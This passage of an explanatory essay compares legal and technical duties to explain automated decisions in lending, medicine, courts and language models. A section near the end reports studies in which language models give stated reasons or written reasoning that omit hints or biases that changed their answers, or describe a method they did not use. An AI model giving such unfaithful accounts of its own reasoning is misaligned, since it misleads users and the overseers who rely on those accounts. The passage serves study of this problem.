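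This makes some explanations impossible even when the lender is willing to give them. It also lets an organisation excuse itself by blaming a supplier that has no contract with the applicant.

American credit law addresses part of the problem by dividing responsibility between the lender and the credit bureau. A lender that relies on a credit report must name the bureau and state that the bureau did not make the decision. The applicant can then get her file from the bureau and dispute errors there, while the lender remains responsible for giving the reasons. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice instead made the agency itself responsible for its score.

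Article 13 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give their customers enough information to interpret the output, but it is among the postponed provisions. If the plain reading of the timetable is right, a welfare office has owed people explanations under Article 86 since August 2026, but its supplier need not provide the information needed for those explanations until December 2027. Until then, the office has to obtain it by contract. A large bank can insist on access to records and advance notice of changes, but a small town buying standard software probably can't.

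### Legal duties and technical methods

Even organisations with access to the model still have to explain how it works in a way that satisfies the law, and researchers have given them limited help. Hummel and colleagues observe that most research on explainable AI focuses more on technical measures of quality than on regulatory compliance.

Different areas of European law require explanations with different properties, and existing methods do not fully provide them. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues found this in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, which compared requirements from several areas, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. A director deciding whether to rely on a system needs to know how far to trust the explanation, which most methods do not indicate. A consumer may care more about understanding the explanation.

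Legal experts also disagree about what counts as a sufficient explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal scholars for their reasoning about explanations that current technical methods produce for automated decisions. Some scholars were sceptical and others optimistic, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The scholars also had some gaps in their technical knowledge. A lender choosing a method today therefore has to guess what a court will accept, although the Dun & Bradstreet ruling has made that easier.

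Some researchers now assess explanation methods against legal requirements. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) has a legal expert sort the Act's requirements by whom the explanation is for and what it must explain, then ranks methods by how well their properties match. This can rule out an unsuitable method, but a good match does not show that a particular explanation is faithful to the model or that its reader will understand it.

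*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to each explanation that describes its meaning and limits. A supplier could use the cards to meet its duty under Article 13, and the organisation making the decision could draw on them for Article 86. The refused applicant's card might include a warning that her Shapley values compare her with the average applicant and do not show what would get her the loan. The lender would still have to add its threshold, any changes a loan officer made, and the name of someone who can correct her file, because the supplier does not have this information.

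## Explanation in medicine, courts and language models

A lender that refuses applicants makes the decision itself and owes them its reasons. In a hospital or court, software usually only provides advice, and a doctor or judge makes the decision and is accountable for the result. The explanation goes to the professional first, and the patient or defendant may never see it. Chatbots raise a different problem, because a long conversation may contain no single decision to explain.

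### Doctors who see a model's reasons

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that existing methods cannot explain a prediction about one patient well enough to help that patient's doctor. Suppose a model detects pneumonia on a chest X-ray and a saliency map highlights part of the lung. The doctor can't tell whether the model responded to cloudy tissue, a sign of pneumonia, or to the outline of the heart, which lies in the same area. She will probably assume the model used whatever she would have looked for. Ghassemi and her co-authors thought explanations could still help developers and auditors, who look for patterns across many cases. For individual patients they preferred thorough testing, as London had in his argument about aspirin and lithium.

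In a 2023 experiment published in JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. The clinicians judged two cases without help and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example so that it diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw saliency maps, which for the biased model highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the illness.

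Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the model's predictions changed that.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The true benefit could be as high as 7 points, or there could be none. About two thirds of the clinicians who answered a question on the subject did not know that a model could be biased in this way, so many had no reason to check the maps for bias. The patients were imaginary, and doctors might look more carefully when treating real ones.

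Studies from 2025 found that explanations had modest benefits on average. Angus Nicolson and colleagues asked sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. A model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, and adding explanations cut it to 14.3, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. Some sonographers did worse with explanations than without. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose pictures of moles and melanomas. Explanations in terms dermatologists use raised their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with the same AI without explanations.

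Sujeong Hur and colleagues measured how far 63 doctors moved their estimates of how much blood a surgical patient would need towards a model's prediction. On average, the doctors moved halfway when they saw only the prediction, 61% of the way when they also saw SHAP values, and 73% when they saw the values with a short clinical note. The doctors relied on the model more when it came with these explanations, but the figures don't show whether that reliance was warranted.

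Regulators ask for less explanation than the research might suggest. In June 2024 the American, Canadian and British regulators of medical devices agreed on principles under which makers should tell users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". A 2016 US law exempts some software from device regulation if doctors can see for themselves the basis for its recommendations. The FDA, the American regulator, revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the model in Jabbour's JAMA experiment would not have qualified. For software that does qualify, the law relies on doctors who can inspect a recommendation to notice when it is wrong, and many clinicians in that experiment did not.

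### A risk score and the two ways of judging it

Judges have fewer ways than doctors to find out whether a prediction was right. If a judge keeps a defendant in prison because of a high risk score, nobody will learn whether he would have reoffended if released.

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had faced new charges within two years. It accurately reported that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also accurately, that a high score meant nearly the same thing for black and white defendants.

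| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Faced new charges within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share of those rated higher-risk who faced new charges | 63% | 59% |
| Share of those without new charges whom COMPAS had rated higher-risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of those with new charges whom COMPAS had rated lower-risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows, while Northpointe emphasised the second. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the rows are connected. For any group,

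share wrongly rated higher-risk = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

where p is the figure in the first row, v the figure in the second and m the figure in the fourth. If v is the same for two groups and p is not, the groups must differ in at least one of the two kinds of error, unless the predictions are perfect. A score therefore cannot satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe as long as the police charge one group more often than the other.

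People could have this argument using only the COMPAS scores and court records, without seeing the formula. Explaining one defendant's score would not have settled it, because the question was which kind of equality a court should aim for.

### What Wisconsin required instead of disclosure

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS charts that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sending him to prison for six years. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he could not check whether the score was accurate because Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, kept its formula secret.

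In *State v. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence without ordering Northpointe to disclose anything. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records used to calculate his COMPAS score. That is a safeguard, but COMPAS uses so many factors that a defendant who doesn't know their weights can't tell which errors are worth disputing.

The court required any report containing a COMPAS score to include warnings to the judge that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups of offenders and not the individual, that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

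The court asked the judge for a justification but left the model unexplained. This resembles Górski's proposal for banks and has the same weakness. A judge who has seen a high score can always find other reasons for a long sentence, and neither the defendant nor the judge may know whether the score made it longer. The warnings have a similar problem, since they advise caution without indicating how much to discount the score.

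The scores may matter less in practice than either side in *Loomis* assumed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on criminal risk scores, reports that the scores have had little or no effect on judges' decisions. If so, making them more accurate would not improve sentencing much, and explaining them better might not either.

Courts now use AI for many other tasks. Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems* mentions sentencing tools in Malaysia and Taiwan and a German court that generates template text for rulings on air passengers' claims. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) reports that judges in England and Wales have access to Microsoft's Copilot, and that some judges and litigants use AI informally, outside any pilot scheme. The review found no British study of how this affects the people in these cases.

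Dancy and Zalnieriute (2026) interviewed judges and lawyers for *AI and Transparency in Judicial Decision Making* and concluded that relying on predictive tools is not always compatible with the openness courts owe the public. A court that buys such a tool may be unable to explain the results because of the developer's trade secrets, as happened with COMPAS. *Enabling contestation* therefore argues that, while a tool is still in development, courts should decide what litigants will be able to see and challenge.

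### The Dublin study of AI-assisted rulings

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested how explanations affect people who lose in court. A November 2026 press release on ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the main results. The underlying paper appears to be *Explanation matters*, which the legal scholar Brian Barry presented at a workshop in 2025, according to Trinity College Dublin's page *Professor Brian Barry*.

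The 859 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. Even with an explanation, most of the averages were close to the middle of the scale, and people still leaned towards appealing.

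The researchers present this as good news for courts. Earlier experiments by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, and that a hearing and an interpretable decision narrow the gap. Someone with a hopeless case is better off if she understands why she lost and does not spend her savings on an appeal. Such appeals also take up limited court time and delay other cases.

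But appeals are also how courts correct their mistakes. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) lists the chance to appeal to a human judge among the important safeguards when AI is involved. The press release does not mention any comparison between correct and mistaken rulings. Without one, if 100 people lose AI-assisted cases and 20 of the rulings are wrong, a fall in the intention to appeal could be among the 80 people whose rulings were correct or the 20 whose rulings were mistaken.

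| | Wrong rulings appealed (of 20) | Right rulings appealed (of 80) | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| An explanation that reassures everyone | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| An explanation that helps people find errors | 16 | 29 | 45 |

A researcher who measured only how many people wanted to appeal would see no difference between the second and third rows. Yet the reassuring explanation leaves 11 wrong rulings unchallenged, while the useful one leaves 4.

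Two results suggest that much of the effect came from reassurance. The general account of how the AI worked reduced the wish to appeal almost as much as the account of the particular recommendation, although a general account can't reveal an error in someone's own case. Feeling respected also accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanation and trust, more than any other factor. People are right to value respect from a court, and Vredenburgh and Maclure would say that they are owed it. But a court could convey respect with a courteous letter that contained no useful information.

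A better experiment would plant errors in some rulings and record who noticed them. It could also test explanations written to help people appeal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that AI could cheaply write letters telling each person what evidence they would need to succeed. If such letters worked, they might increase appeals specifically in cases the court had decided wrongly.

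There is another reason to keep appeals open when a language model drafts the ruling. Researchers in Ireland ran simulated legal contests using evidence from real cases. One of them told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, that the models' conclusions depended heavily on the arguments put to them. A person with a poor lawyer could therefore lose a case she should have won and still be given a fluent explanation for the ruling.

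### Whether a language model's reasons are the real ones

A language model will produce reasons for anything it has written if a user asks. It generates those reasons the same way as the rest of its text, so they may not describe how it reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

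The reasoning that newer models write out before they answer ought to be better evidence of how they reached the answer, but it can leave out what influenced it. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and that of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39%.

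METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a similar test a few months later with hints that were difficult to use. When a model had to work through a hint step by step to exploit it, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. Written reasoning therefore seems to reflect long calculations well but small influences poorly. This is reassuring for safety researchers who want to catch a model planning something complicated, but less so for job applicants, because a model can mark someone down for a foreign name without any calculation.

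Nguyen and colleagues take a more favourable view of stated reasons. They point out that human officials answer for the explanations they give, not for unobservable mental processes, so a model's rationale can serve as an account of its conduct even if the model produced it afterwards. They trained three small models on examples that justified breaking social norms, then gave them dilemmas such as whether to reveal a secret that a user was keeping from a partner. The models' rationales shifted from following safety rules towards self-interest, sometimes expressed in safety terms such as "setting boundaries". An auditor could trace that change to the training data.

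They also found that instructions from whoever deploys a model could suppress or bring out these rationales. A company could improve its model's stated reasons with a hidden instruction, without the knowledge of the people affected. Auditors would need to see the instructions as well as the rationales.

Researchers can independently check the reasons a model gives by studying its internals. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When a user asked how it had got the correct answer, 95, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, but the network had not used that method.

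Such a study can show that a stated reason is false, but it can't yet find the true reason for every output. The researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those captured only part of the computation. Understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours. A welfare office could not do this for each claimant, though a regulator might do it for a sample of cases.

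### Taking the decision away from the language model

Some researchers would rather use language models only to read documents and leave the decision to something people can check. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents one such system, VERDICT, which decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. Leonelli's proposal for a benefits office divides the work similarly.

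The researchers first measured how reliable existing systems' stated reasons were. They took cases in which a language model had judged a patient ineligible, edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and ran the system again. If those were the real and only reasons, the decision should have changed. It changed in 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Another language model made the edits, and a clinician who checked some of them found about 80% valid. A system may also have given a real reason but left out a second one that still ruled the patient out. That omission still matters, because a patient who waited months for a blood test to improve and then learned of another obstacle would feel misled.

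VERDICT works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the trial's written criteria into precise conditions, such as a minimum level of kidney function. It then looks for each fact in the patient's record. If a fact is missing, a stated policy may supply a default value, and the system marks it as assumed.
2. A solver, which is a program that applies the rules of logic, checks whether the facts can satisfy all the conditions.
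3. A second solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision.
4. A language model puts the result into ordinary words.

Written out, the system computes

DECIDE(y, x, Π) = (d, γ, ρ, δ)

from the trial's criteria y, the patient's record x and the policies on missing facts Π. Here d is the decision, γ the logical steps that led to it, ρ the assumptions it rests on, and δ the conditions that would have to change to reverse it. If someone changes the conditions in δ and runs the solver again, the new decision is guaranteed to differ from d. A counterfactual for a black box can be just as accurate, but VERDICT can also show the rule that makes it true.

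This did not reduce accuracy. With GPT-4.1 reading the documents, VERDICT decided 90.2% of 552 cases correctly, compared with 87.9% for the best system that used only a language model. It also treated missing facts consistently, whereas language models given explicit rules for missing facts followed them in at most 81% of cases. A clinician compared its explanations with those of two other systems in 32 pairs and preferred VERDICT's in 24, with five ties.

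The guarantee covers only what happens after the first step, in which the language model may misread a document, as it may in Leonelli's design. Here the formal proof may make the mistake look more trustworthy. In a second test, the researchers examined all 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with the official answer. They traced 10 of the disagreements to mistranslated criteria and 31 to the way the system filled in missing facts. Both tests used only synthetic patient records, which were tidier than real ones.

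VERDICT also works only where someone has already written the rules. Clinical trials have published criteria, and many welfare benefits have conditions set by law. A lender could use the same design to apply a scorecard, but the solver could not predict who will repay a loan. There are no agreed rules for how a chatbot should comfort a grieving user or suggest a career.

### Comparing the settings

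Beaudouin and colleagues recommend choosing an explanation method only after establishing who the explanation is for, what harm the system could do and what the law requires. Their example is a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. A crash investigator needs a detailed record of everything the car computed. The driver only needs to be told, in time to brake, that the car has not recognised the cyclist. They add that explanations have costs, including creating and storing the records, and are worth giving only if the benefits to society are greater.

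The table compares the settings by who receives the explanation, what that person can do with it, and whether there is another way to check the answer.

| Setting | Who receives it | What they can do with it | Another way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | The applicant | Correct the file, ask for a review, improve her chances | Records for wrong data; nothing shows whether a refused applicant would have repaid |
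| Gig work and benefits | The worker or claimant | Reply to an accusation, send missing evidence | Trip data, receipts, official records |
| Medicine | Usually the doctor | Accept or reject the advice, order more tests | Biopsies, scans, the patient's progress |
| Courts | The judge, and sometimes the defendant | The judge can discount a score; the defendant can dispute facts or appeal | Records for wrong data; outcomes only for people who go free |
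| Language models | The user | Ask again, look elsewhere, ignore the answer | Sources for facts and tests for code; often nothing for personal advice |

Doctors are in the strongest position because they can order another test when an explanation looks wrong or is missing, and they usually want the same outcome as the patient. Weak results for explanations are therefore less alarming in diagnosis than in lending, as long as doctors do order the tests.

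A defendant in prison, like a refused borrower, has no chance to prove the prediction wrong. But he has a lawyer, a public hearing and a judge who must give reasons, none of which a lender has to provide. These safeguards make a secret score easier to tolerate if the judge relies on it very little, and harder if she relies on it a lot.

Much of what people do with a chatbot meets none of the three conditions under which Doshi-Velez and colleagues think society expects an explanation. If a user dislikes a poem, for example, nobody else is affected. But when the same model screens job applications or summarises evidence for a judge, the people affected need the same explanation they would need from any other system used there. An employer that replaces its scoring software with a language model still has to tell a rejected applicant which facts counted against her, and it will find it harder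 to check whether the reasons it gives her are true.
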